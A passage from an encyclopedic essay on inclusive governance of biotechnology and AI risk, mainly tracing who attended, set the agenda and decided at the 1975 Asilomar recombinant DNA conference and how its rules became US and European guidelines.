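# Inclusive governance of biotechnology and AI risk beyond Western scientific communities

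## Background: scientists who set the rules for their own research

Governance of a risky technology includes all the ways people steer its development and use, such as laws, regulators, grant conditions, journal policies, professional codes and the habits students learn in the laboratory. In biotechnology, and later in artificial intelligence (AI), researchers have done a good deal of this steering themselves. The model case is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where a group of mostly American and European molecular biologists drafted safety rules for their own experiments. Inclusive governance would also give a say in such decisions to scientists and governments elsewhere, and to the ordinary people who would live with the consequences of an accident or go without a benefit.

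### Recombinant DNA, containment and misuse

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, traces the technique to a few California laboratories in the early 1970s. Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA molecules using restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, then put recombined DNA into plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves independently of the chromosomes. They showed that bacteria would multiply these plasmids, which made it possible to produce a foreign gene in quantity.

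The usual host bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether a strain carrying genes from a dangerous microbe could leave the building inside a laboratory worker and spread. Biologists who discussed the results at a 1973 meeting wrote to the heads of the US national academies that they knew of no established hazard but thought it prudent to take the possibility seriously. Berg later recalled that there were no data showing a health risk, and also none "absolving the planned experiments of any risk".

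The biologists' technical solution was to contain engineered organisms in the laboratory, using physical barriers and weakened host strains that survive poorly outside laboratory conditions. Barriers range from gloves and closed doors to sealed suits and filtered air, and laboratories now rank them in biosafety levels from 1 to 4. The 1975 recommendations matched the level of containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. Containment is of little use when people intend to plant an engineered crop or release an engineered mosquito.

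It also does little against people with bad intentions. Biosafety is protection against accidents with biological material, such as a leak or an infected technician, and biosecurity is protection against its theft or misuse. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) follows the World Health Organization in adding a further danger, that published results may help a stranger do harm. The organisation calls work that carries this danger dual-use research of concern, and *Dual use in the 21st century* (Ienca and Vayena, 2018) quotes its definition of the term as research "intended for benefit, but which might easily be misapplied to do harm". One line of work can raise all these worries. In 2011 researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed between ferrets. Some critics feared an escape from the laboratory, others feared misuse of the published method, and in 2014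 the US government paused its funding for research of this type.

### Self-governance and its tools

Scientific self-governance means that researchers set and police the limits on their own work, with little or no direct legislation. Its most dramatic tool is the moratorium, a temporary halt to a kind of research or use. Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking others to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until a conference could meet. Everyone appears to have complied, although Berg admitted that the delay might mean losing some worthwhile science. Some moratoriums are involuntary, such as the one flu researchers faced when their funding stopped.

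The American Society for Microbiology's professional code obliges members to discourage the use of microbes as weapons and to report misuse. Many community laboratories, where people practise biology outside universities and companies, require members to accept a code of ethics, according to Sundaram. Companies that make DNA to order have formed a consortium. In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022), researchers familiar with it say its rules are largely voluntary and cover only about 80% of orders. One of the consortium's founders recalled having to "stare down" people who thought a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it.

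Funders have more power to enforce rules. After 1975 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, set up a committee to write guidelines for recombinant DNA. According to *Pathogen Security*, a 2015 article, any institution that took federal money for such research had to follow the guidelines, which forbade some experiments. Some laboratories with no government grant followed them as well. This was partly self-governance, since a government agency used its grants to enforce rules that grew out of the scientists' own recommendations.

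Journals could act as a last check before publication, but few had prepared for it. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports a survey by David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, who wrote to 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and one editor seems to have thought the question was about using two methods of peer review.

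### The case for expert control, and the conflict of interest

Researchers who defend self-governance argue that the people running an experiment learn what it can do long before legislators do. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to steer while people know least about its effects, and that by the time the effects are clear, money and habit have entrenched it. Legislation tends to arrive after that point, whereas guidelines can change whenever the scientific judgement of a risk changes. Nathan and Hyams interviewed a microbiologist, now working on policy, who said of self-governance that "it's really our only option".

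Knowing a subject does not settle who should decide about it. Sundaram distinguishes between being "an authority" on a subject and being "in authority" over decisions about it. A virologist can estimate the chance that a virus escapes from a lab, but has no special standing to decide how large a chance the neighbours should have to bear, or for what benefit.

The virologist also has a stake in the answer, because careers and grants depend on the work going ahead. An AI researcher interviewed by Nathan and Hyams spoke of putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". *Pathogen Security* lists as a benefit of the 1975 process that "by being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation". Supporters will see this as a gain in flexibility, while critics will see it as a conflict of interest.

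Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, mostly oppose self-regulation, which they write that scientists prefer "like most special interest groups". They would accept it for decisions about what to publish, but they want federal funding to depend on independent review by panels with social and political as well as biological expertise. Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) proposes a separate US agency, on the ground that air travel, finance, chemical production and nuclear power already have independent oversight. One weakness of this comparison is that aircraft inspectors check for known types of failure against settled standards, while in a young field the people who best understand what might fail are mostly those doing the work.

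German institutions have publicly disagreed about how to govern dual-use research. The Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, recommended national legislation, while the national academy of sciences and the main research funder preferred scientific self-regulation, with a wider remit for research ethics committees. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, objects that these committees are also professional bodies and concludes that professional self-governance does not adequately preserve biosecurity.

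### What scientists themselves think

Some scientists want to be left alone, while others want outside governance. A leading biologist told Nathan and Hyams that certain colleagues "generally don't want to be governed", but complained that in his own field "we can't get anyone else to govern us". Nathan and Hyams interviewed only fifteen AI and biotechnology researchers, four fifths of them in the United States, so the interviews are more useful for understanding how such researchers reason than for estimating how common their opinions are. Many described a pull towards "understanding and building stuff" that left policy as an optional interest. They tended to present themselves as exceptions to their colleagues' indifference, and they often criticised neighbouring fields most sharply. One researcher used to the norms around DNA synthesis was amazed that protein design had none.

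In early 2022, Greene and colleagues surveyed 127 researchers at one prestigious American university to test whether they met their own standards for considering risk. All the respondents worked directly with genetic material in living things. Each said how often a typical scientist in the field should consider one kind of risk, then how often they considered it themselves. Respondents met their own standard if they considered the risk at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should.

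| Kind of risk | Felt at least some unofficial responsibility | Had formal training | Faculty who met their own standard | Other staff and students who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | 71% | 70% | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 82% | 13% | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Release of dangerous information | 93% | 7% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

The sense of duty was widespread, and it was strongest for the risk on which respondents had the least training. Only seven people thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to think about risk. The groups are very small, and almost everyone worked in a low-containment laboratory, so the exact fractions matter less than the direction, which is the same in nearly every cell of the table. Self-governance relies on people acting without supervision, but most respondents did not meet the standard they had set for themselves.

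A larger and older survey shows which controls scientists will accept. For the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, published in 2009, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) contacted 10,000 life scientists who were AAAS members, and 1,570 replied. Of those who answered the question, 82% wanted professional societies to have codes of conduct for dual-use research. Almost 60% would have accepted a funder requiring applicants to attest that they had considered misuse. Opinion split evenly, at 40% each way, on whether a researcher's institution should review risky proposals before submission. Only 26% supported more federal oversight, while 46% opposed it. Support fell as measures gained more power to stop an experiment. Two thirds of respondents did not know whether any society they belonged to had a code of conduct for dual-use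 research, and 85 people said the AAAS had one when it did not.

Studies in Switzerland have found different attitudes to regulation among life scientists. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports discussions with more than 40 academic life scientists, who thought themselves best suited to judge the security of their work and were sceptical of both laws and codes. They proposed a one-sentence pledge, comparable to the Hippocratic oath. For *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, Engel-Glatter and Ienca (2018) interviewed life scientists who also worked in Switzerland. All of them believed in freedom of research, but a majority supported some form of regulation. The difference may depend on whether scientists are asked about a specific control or about regulation in general.

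AI researchers look similar in some respects. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024. Two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, and a majority thought that the technology industry has too much say over research priorities. When asked for their single biggest worry, however, respondents most often named what other people might do with the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. About 8% of the people invited took part, and the survey was only in English, so it probably reached those who already cared about such questions.

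### Presence, agenda and decision

Nathan and Hyams's interviewees took self-government to mean that scientists take part, and the word "stakeholders" rarely came up. One AI researcher, asked whether everyone affected by a technology might help to govern it, was in favour but said, "I struggle to think about how that could happen technically or politically."

Taking part can mean being in the room (presence), choosing what is discussed there (agenda), or having power over the outcome through a vote, a veto or a legal right to refuse (decision). UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the survey that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, found that AI researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the choice of what to build. A group involved on those terms could have presence and nothing more. If a hospital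 convened a citizens' panel this way to discuss a diagnostic program, the members could talk about how doctors should use it and how much explanation patients should get. But others would already have decided whether to build the program or spend the money on nurses, and the hospital could ignore the panel's recommendations.

A community can also have power over a study without helping to set the research agenda. A village may have the right to refuse a field trial, but if nobody asks it which disease researchers should work on, it can only accept or decline what outsiders propose.

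### Countries, publics and the Global South

Including countries is different from including their publics, because a government may speak for few of its people. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms held authority, and whether the rules were national or international. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation, while Lundgren and Tallberg describe official US policy as favouring innovation and market-led governance. An American delegation to an international meeting would therefore take a position that the American public, on this evidence, does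 not share.

Priorities differed by class as well as nationality. Highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did, and more on government authority over firms. Delegates presumably come mostly from that group. A survey also includes people only in a limited way, since the researchers picked the three dimensions and respondents could not choose a proposal to keep AI out of policing altogether.

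Global South is a convenient label for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The same survey gives some basis for it, since Brazilian, Indian and South African respondents all preferred international rules on AI to national ones. But they differed on who should hold authority. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, whereas the Chinese, German, British and American samples all favoured governments.

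China fits the label least well. O'Donovan and colleagues count it among low- and middle-income countries, while Lundgren and Tallberg treat it as one of the two dominant AI powers, and their Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. Which countries the label covers affects what anyone can claim on their behalf. In the survey of AI researchers, 714 respondents (17%) worked in low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of them were in China or India, which leaves fewer than 300 people for the other 45 countries on the list.

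## How the 1975 Asilomar conference was put together

The conference grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg was planning in 1971, which would have used SV40, a monkey virus, to carry foreign genes into animal cells. A further step would have put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and some lots of early polio vaccine had contained it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz talked about the plan that June at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to warn him against putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and so had helped to run the system he was writing about, but he also drew on the conference tapes and archives.

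### Erice and the 1973 letter

Within weeks Berg lectured on his plan at a summer school in Erice, Sicily, sponsored by NATO and the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). EMBO, a private association of leading molecular biologists, was founded in 1964, partly to close the gap with American research. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, reports that students could propose subjects for informal evening sessions, and that 26 of them chose genetic engineering. About eighty people drank beer and argued until midnight.

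Accounts of the evening differ. Berg remembered a discussion of the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. John Lear wrote in a 1978 book that the young Europeans had Hitler in mind and talked about human engineering and the control of behaviour, while Berg wanted to discuss health hazards and "couldn't get a word in edgewise". Cobb points out factual errors in Lear's account, so it needs some caution. If Lear was right about the subject, students in 1971 discussed questions that the organisers of the 1975 conference left out. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that Asilomar also narrowed the public debate to laboratory safety, after people in West Germany and the United States had argued through the 1960s about cloning, eugenics and the remaking of human beings.

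Berg consulted other scientists, and that autumn he put off the step involving *E. coli*. He also proposed a meeting on the dangers of tumour viruses, which took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre that Stanford scientists liked. About 100 biomedical scientists came, all but one or two of them American, and the organisers made no effort to invite the press. The experts found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans.

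Recombinant DNA itself became the issue in June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a week-long summer meeting in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer told the participants about joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, of the Cambridge Molecular Biology Laboratory in England, asked the two chairs to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale University, set aside about half an hour on the last morning. The participants still there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a committee, and they agreed to publish their request as a letter, which *Science* printed that September.

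### The Berg letter of July 1974

At Singer's suggestion, the Academy gave Berg the task. He chose six colleagues, all working in the United States, and they met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wanted an international meeting. Berg recalled Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments.

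The group expanded after the meeting, mainly because Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids, objected. When he learned that no plasmid expert had taken part, he feared that the committee would restrict his field and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign, then added Boyer and two others. All eleven signers worked at American institutions.

They published their report, usually called the Berg letter, in July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to join the signers in deferring two kinds of experiment:

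- Making new self-copying plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. Moving a gene for penicillin resistance into a species that penicillin still kills would be an example.
- Joining DNA from cancer-causing viruses, or from other animal viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Berg's postponed experiment was of this kind.

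The signers also asked researchers to "carefully weigh" any plan to join animal DNA to a plasmid, but did not ask them to stop. They wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. According to Fredrickson, reviewers at the Academy strengthened the international emphasis late in the drafting because the Academy's president did not want the report to look like a private letter from some scientists to their colleagues.

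Some Europeans were suspicious all the same. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes Charles Weissmann, a Zürich molecular biologist on EMBO's council, who told an interviewer that one person had accused the Americans of setting up a "closed shop". On this view, the Americans had some interesting first results, would probably carry on with the work, and were using the moratorium to stop others from taking up the technique. Weissmann said the idea was going round, but did not say that he agreed with it.

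Governments reacted quickly. The French research funding agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews that summer. In Britain, a committee under Eric Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, began work before the end of July. In its report, published in January 1975, the committee was fairly optimistic that containment would control the hazards.

### Choosing and paying for the guests

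The committee that organised the conference met at MIT on 10 September 1974 and discussed foreign participation first. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recalled in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the plan had been for a meeting of "involved scientists" from throughout the world. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist on the committee, told the participants on the first morning that they had been invited for their expertise or their involvement in the science. That rule admitted a geneticist from Warsaw but left out laboratory cleaners and city health officers, and nobody attended as an organisation's delegate.

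Berg asked for suggestions, but he chose the final list of delegates himself. Cobb agrees that the choice seems to have been largely personal, though he relies on Fredrickson for this and notes that nobody has studied how they were selected.

In September, Berg invited two EMBO members, Sydney Brenner and Niels Jerne, to join the organising committee. Brenner was a molecular biologist at Cambridge, and Jerne, a Dane, directed an immunology institute in Basel and chaired EMBO's council. Berg wrote that he "desperately" needed more members, particularly from Europe. He argued that the conference could have an international impact only if people from outside the United States helped organise it and, more importantly, helped write its recommendations. He also pointed out to Jerne that, because Jerne was neither French nor German, his presence would not stir up the rivalry between those two countries.

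Brenner accepted at once, suggested delegates and kept Berg informed about the British inquiry. Jerne hesitated, agreed after a second letter, and then did nothing. He explained after the meeting that he had been in bed with fever and bronchitis. A year later John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, remembered a telephone call in which Jerne gave several reasons for staying away, including that "the whole damn thing was wrong". Without Jerne, Brenner was the only member of the organising committee from outside the United States.

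Most of the money came from the United States. The Academy sponsored the conference, and the National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute (part of the NIH) paid for it. European governments contributed through the European Molecular Biology Conference, a treaty body of Western European states that financed EMBO's programme. In September Berg discussed travel costs with John Kendrew, EMBO's secretary general, over dinner in Cambridge. In November Berg sent Tooze a list of possible guests and asked how many EMBO could support. In December the governments set aside about US$6,000.

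Split evenly, the grant would have given each of the 35 or so European scientists who went about $170, so it probably paid the full fare of only a few. Kendrew thought the grant was politically important because it was the first time Western European governments had been involved in the conference. EMBO's council named five delegates, who were to report back to those governments.

### Who was there

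The Asilomar participant list, which Fredrickson reprints, has 144 people on it, excluding the press, with 90 based in the United States and 54 in fifteen other countries. Some recent accounts are therefore wrong to say that only the United States and Britain had scientists there.

| Where participants worked | Number |
|---|---|
| United States | 90 |
| Britain | 11 |
| France, Switzerland and West Germany | 6 each |
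| Soviet Union | 5 |
| Canada | 4 |
| Australia, Japan and the Netherlands | 3 each |
| Italy | 2 |
| Belgium, Denmark, Israel, Poland and Sweden | 1 each |

Foreign participants were therefore 37.5% of the total, more than the "almost one-third" that Cassata and de Chadarevian give. Fredrickson writes of about 60 foreigners from 12 countries, which does not match the list he prints. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a German study of the recombinant DNA debate, counts 155 people, including 16 journalists. The totals may differ because of who turned up and which officials each historian includes. The differences are small, and in every count the participants came from more than two countries.

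The list records participants' workplaces, not their nationalities, so Brenner, who was South African, appears as a British participant. It includes nobody who worked in Africa, Latin America, or Asia outside Japan and Israel. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, also describes China and the Global South as completely absent, and adds that there were few women and that virtually everyone was white.

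The claim about two countries is much closer to the truth if it refers only to the speakers and drafters. The printed programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists 31 speakers and panel chairs, all with American or British affiliations. It lists one of them, Julian Davies, as a Wisconsin scientist, while the participant list has him as a professor in Geneva. Three working groups drafted rules for the conference to discuss, and their 20 members were also American or British.

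| Role | United States | Britain | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 90 | 11 | 43 |
| Speakers and panel chairs on the programme | 26 | 5 | 0 |
| Members of the working groups | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Organising committee at the conference | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Scientists from fourteen countries therefore attended without any formal part in setting the agenda. They could speak from the floor, and some did important work outside the sessions. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, for example, was one of the virus specialists there who worked on safer carriers for foreign DNA. But other people had written the texts for discussion before the Japanese and Polish delegates arrived.

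Four lawyers attended, although Leber counts one of them as a medical ethicist. A few scientists came from companies, including Merck, General Electric and Searle. The sixteen journalists had agreed not to file stories until the conference ended. Brandt describes the discussions as largely behind closed doors. That is fair with regard to the public, but the reporters sat through all the discussions and could tape them to prepare their stories.

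### What stayed off the agenda

For most of the programme, experts explained their work to other experts, with long sessions on plasmids, gut bacteria and tumour viruses. Baltimore said in his opening talk that the discussion of hazards mattered more than the discussion of benefits. He then excluded biological warfare, saying that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for it but that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question".

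On the eve of the meeting, the working group on plasmids finished a report whose last paragraph named military use as perhaps the greatest danger of altered microbes. The group wanted the conference to call for an international treaty against making such organisms for any military purpose. One member, Richard Novick, campaigned against biological weapons. The organising committee left the paragraph out of the final statement. When a participant asked why, Baltimore said the omission was deliberate, because opinion had split over whether military use was a practical question or a philosophical one about the right to free inquiry.

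Berg found wording that only a few people opposed. Under it, nobody should do a certain class of experiments with the containment "available today". The word "today" left open whether better containment might make these experiments acceptable. The wording did not mention weapons.

Cobb wonders why Matthew Meselson of Harvard University was not at the conference. Meselson had isolated the first restriction enzyme and helped persuade President Nixon to give up the American biological weapons programme in 1969. No trace of an invitation survives in his papers or, as far as Cobb could find, in Berg's. The existing treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after the conference, may have made the subject seem less pressing. But the Soviet Union had secretly begun a programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar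 were involved in it. The Soviet biologist Alexander Goldfarb had asked the meeting to support his attempt to leave the country, but the participants ignored his request.

Ethics had a small place on the programme. The entry for Wednesday evening listed a lawyers' session on risk and responsibility "with touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned". Daniel Singer, a lawyer and the husband of Maxine Singer, told the scientists that the public was paying for their research and would have to have a say. Alexander Capron, a law professor, predicted that government would insist on a part in regulation. Another law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how an injured worker might sue, and suggested that the US labour secretary could end up with authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, the session made the scientists more determined to unite and settle the rules themselves.

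That morning the organisers had handed out an open letter from Science for the People, an American group of politically radical scientists. Its nine signers worked at Harvard, MIT and Boston University, and included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. They wrote that such decisions "must not be made without public participation" and doubted that molecular biologists on their own could regulate the field wisely. They asked for the moratorium to continue until measures to widen public involvement were in place. The conference did not formally discuss the letter, and Brenner later said that most people "just read and threw away" their copies.

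The group was absent from the meeting partly by choice. Berg had invited Beckwith, who did not come. Another signer, Jonathan King, said that having "one left guy" at a conference of a hundred and fifty people would have been "a set-up". One invitation would have given the group a seat at the meeting, but its members wanted to change who made the decision.

Money was not on the agenda either. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique of genetic engineering. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out before or during the meeting, people would have seen self-regulation as a way to get rich quickly. Most of the participants, who were weighing how much risk laboratory workers and the public should accept, presumably did not know that two of the universities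 with scientists at the meeting stood to profit if the work went ahead.

### Matching containment to estimated risk

In the conference's final statement, the organisers asked researchers to make containment an essential part of an experiment's design and to match it to the estimated risk. They set out four levels, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Physical measures ranged from careful laboratory technique to rooms with restricted access and lower air pressure than their surroundings, so that air would flow inward.

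Scientists would add biological barriers to these, using a weakened host bacterium and a plasmid or virus that could grow only in that host. Brenner led a session on this idea on the second afternoon. A group of specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer version of the virus on paper.

The participants agreed that researchers copying pieces of mouse DNA in bacteria would need a moderate-risk laboratory and a host shown to have restricted growth outside it, because mammalian DNA could contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Researchers could copy frog DNA in a low-risk laboratory with the safest host available, unless the animal made a dangerous product. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only minimal precautions. The participants also agreed that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly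 dangerous microbes, clone genes for toxins, or grow large batches of organisms that could make harmful products.

The scheme let most work resume, and it gave scientists a reason to develop weaker hosts, because safer hosts reduced the need for expensive containment rooms. Its weak point was the estimate of risk, since nobody had measured how dangerous mouse DNA in a bacterium was. It ranked mouse DNA as riskier than frog DNA because a virus from a closer relative of humans seemed more likely to infect people, which was a reasonable guess. The working group on animal and plant DNA had a further difficulty, because the experiments it wanted to restrict were the ones that could have supplied the missing data.

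The drafts also differed in how cautious they were. The plasmid group brought a long classification of experiments with extensive restrictions, and Watson responded by calling for an end to the moratorium without such categories. The animal virus group produced two pages, and all but one of its members thought existing safety rules for cancer viruses were sufficient for the great majority of experiments. The exception, NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, signed a minority report asking researchers to wait for safer carriers. A day later the group changed its position and recommended biological as well as physical barriers for inserting viral or animal DNA into bacteria.

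### The last morning

Baltimore warned the participants on the first day that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The organising committee stayed up on Wednesday night to write a provisional statement, and every participant had a copy when the final session opened at 8.30 on Thursday 27 February. Berg had until noon to get them to agree.

Several people asked how they could change the wording. When one asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred a more informal way of reaching consensus. Brenner then forced a show of hands on his own sentence, which won overwhelming support: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Agreement became harder when the discussion reached containment levels for particular experiments, and one scientist protested that his group's careful work had "been prostituted".

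When the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen objected loudly that he could not support a text without seeing its wording, which participants had been amending all morning. One observer counted only about four votes against, including those of Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski, a molecular biologist from Wisconsin, later said that they had also voted against, which would make five.

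The lopsided vote overstates the agreement in the room. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had spent much of the week criticising the proceedings, voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues and thought he had to leave the matter open. Participants could accept or reject a package that five people had drafted overnight, and rejecting it would have left them with no rules and a moratorium of uncertain length. They still had power over the outcome, and a scientist from Moscow had the same vote as one from Stanford. A spokesman for the Soviet delegation closed the meeting by saying that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

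### From provisional statement to US guidelines

The NIH had already set up the advisory committee that the Berg letter requested. The committee held its first meeting the day after the conference ended and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States. Participants had approved the statement by a show of hands at an invitation-only meeting, and it became a condition of federal funding before any legislature had considered it. The National Academy of Sciences did not approve the final text until 20 May, and *Science* published it on 6 June.

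During 1975 the committee developed the interim rules into detailed guidelines, settling the main points at a meeting in La Jolla, California, that December. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They appeared in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, in July, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives that month for their release. The guidelines kept the structure agreed at Asilomar, requiring a combination of physical and biological containment for each class of experiment. The physical containment levels went up to P4, the maximum-security level.

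The guidelines were not law, and some communities wanted stricter controls. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a plan for a P3 laboratory at Harvard, the second-highest containment level, led the city council to hold public hearings and appoint a citizens' committee. In 1977 the city passed the first local ordinance on recombinant DNA research in the United States.

### EMBO's part in the rules

EMBO's delegates wrote their first report on the last day of the conference. That July they advised the European governments to use the Asilomar report and the Ashby report as interim guidance. They also proposed a standing committee of experts, which the governments agreed to fund. Britain's representatives wanted the committee to keep to technical matters and leave regulation to national governments, and its terms of reference gave it no regulatory powers.

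The committee still influenced the rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Two of its members, Brenner and Tooze, attended the La Jolla meeting. At its first meeting, in a Heathrow Airport hotel in February 1976, the committee proposed that Western European countries other than Britain adopt the coming American guidelines. Tooze had noted that many smaller countries expected the committee's advice. The German biochemist Hans Georg Zachau argued that Europe could not arrive at rules substantially different from the American ones, and so should adopt them in principle.

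The committee also wanted the American rules to become no stricter. Its minutes describe them as "the upper limit of stringency necessary". Weissmann wrote to the NIH a few days later that the available evidence did not justify any further tightening. Shortly before the guidelines came out, the science journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO as having a kind of "veto power" over them. EMBO could not block them, but the NIH had to consider that scientists would do the work in Europe if the American rules were much stricter.

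Pressure to relax the rules grew from 1977, as scientists came to agree that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous. That November the EMBO committee recommended much lighter containment for work with the strain, and in December Tooze told an NIH hearing that the American requirements were too strict. France had meanwhile drafted milder ones. It had also allowed an experiment on the DNA of adenovirus, which causes respiratory infections, in a P3 laboratory, when American scientists would have needed P4. *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were doing studies that the American guidelines still barred.

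In January 1978 EMBO and the NIH held a workshop at Ascot, England, for selected virologists. The virologists concluded that cloning the DNA of a virus was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. The NIH put most of the virologists' recommendations into revised guidelines that December. The revision also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

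EMBO had evidence for its position, and it commissioned more. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into plasmids and tested how well the resulting molecules infected mouse cells. None was as infective as the viral DNA alone, and most were much less so. But EMBO's committee had called for relaxing the guidelines before these results came in. It also had a competitive motive, arguing that stricter guidelines in Europe would put molecular biologists "at a disadvantage", and it opposed new national laws on recombinant DNA like those under discussion in West Germany and Denmark. The committee gave European scientists a real share in the decisions, but it had no members from outside science.

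### Britain's advisory group

In the summer of 1976 an official British working party under Robert Williams, the director of the Public Health Laboratory Service, published its own code of practice. Compared with the American guidelines, the code required stricter physical containment, went into less detail on weakened organisms, and relied more on staff training and each laboratory's safety committee.

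The main institutional difference was a national board, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which reviewed experiments case by case. Its members included scientists, representatives of other laboratory staff such as technicians, and representatives of the public. The Asilomar organisers had given no seats to representatives of the public or of other laboratory staff. The board was advisory and could discuss only what researchers submitted, so the public had some influence over decisions but little say in what scientists chose to study.

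EMBO's experts compared the two systems and left each country to choose between them. The European Science Foundation, a body of national research councils and academies, recommended the British code to its members in autumn 1976. Tooze found the NIH more cooperative than almost any of the European advisory groups. Brenner later devised a method for the British group to estimate risk using probabilities, but the EMBO committee, which included him, advised other countries against adopting it. The organisers of the Ascot workshop, held about an hour from London, did not officially invite the British group.

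## Was Asilomar too narrow? The criticism and the defence

Critics of the 1975 conference make three separate complaints. The first is that nobody came from the Global South and few people came from outside the life sciences. The second is about the agenda. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's verdict that the meeting dealt with the safety of the new tools, and so with "the means, not the ends". The third is about who decided. Senator Edward Kennedy said that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

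### The case against the model

The fullest statement of the criticism came in 2015, after the arrival of CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap method of altering DNA at almost any chosen site. That March, a group including Berg and Baltimore proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. In May, the US National Academies announced an international summit on such changes and cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. In *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015) objected to the precedent. Their argument has five premises.

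1. The human genome belongs equally to every member of the species, so decisions about altering it must answer to humanity as a whole.
2. A powerful technology governs lives much as a law does, because it changes what people regard as normal. Prenatal testing lets parents prevent the birth of a seriously ill child, and disability groups fear that it marks their members as accidents who should never have been born.
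3. At Asilomar, scientists reduced this kind of choice to the hazards they knew best, mainly an engineered organism escaping from a laboratory. Everyone else then had to defer to them.
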